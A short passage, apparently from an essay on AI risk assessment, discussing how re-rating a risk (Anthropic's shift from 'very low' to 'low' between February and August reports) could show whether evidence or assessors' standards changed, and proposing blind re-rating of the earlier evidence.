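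Re-rating can also show that a company has become stricter. According to thezvi, Anthropic called a risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in its August report. The assessors knew the earlier rating, and "very low" has no strict definition, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence or their standard had changed. Re-rating only the February evidence, without showing assessors the earlier rating, would help to answer this, because any difference would have to come from the assessors.
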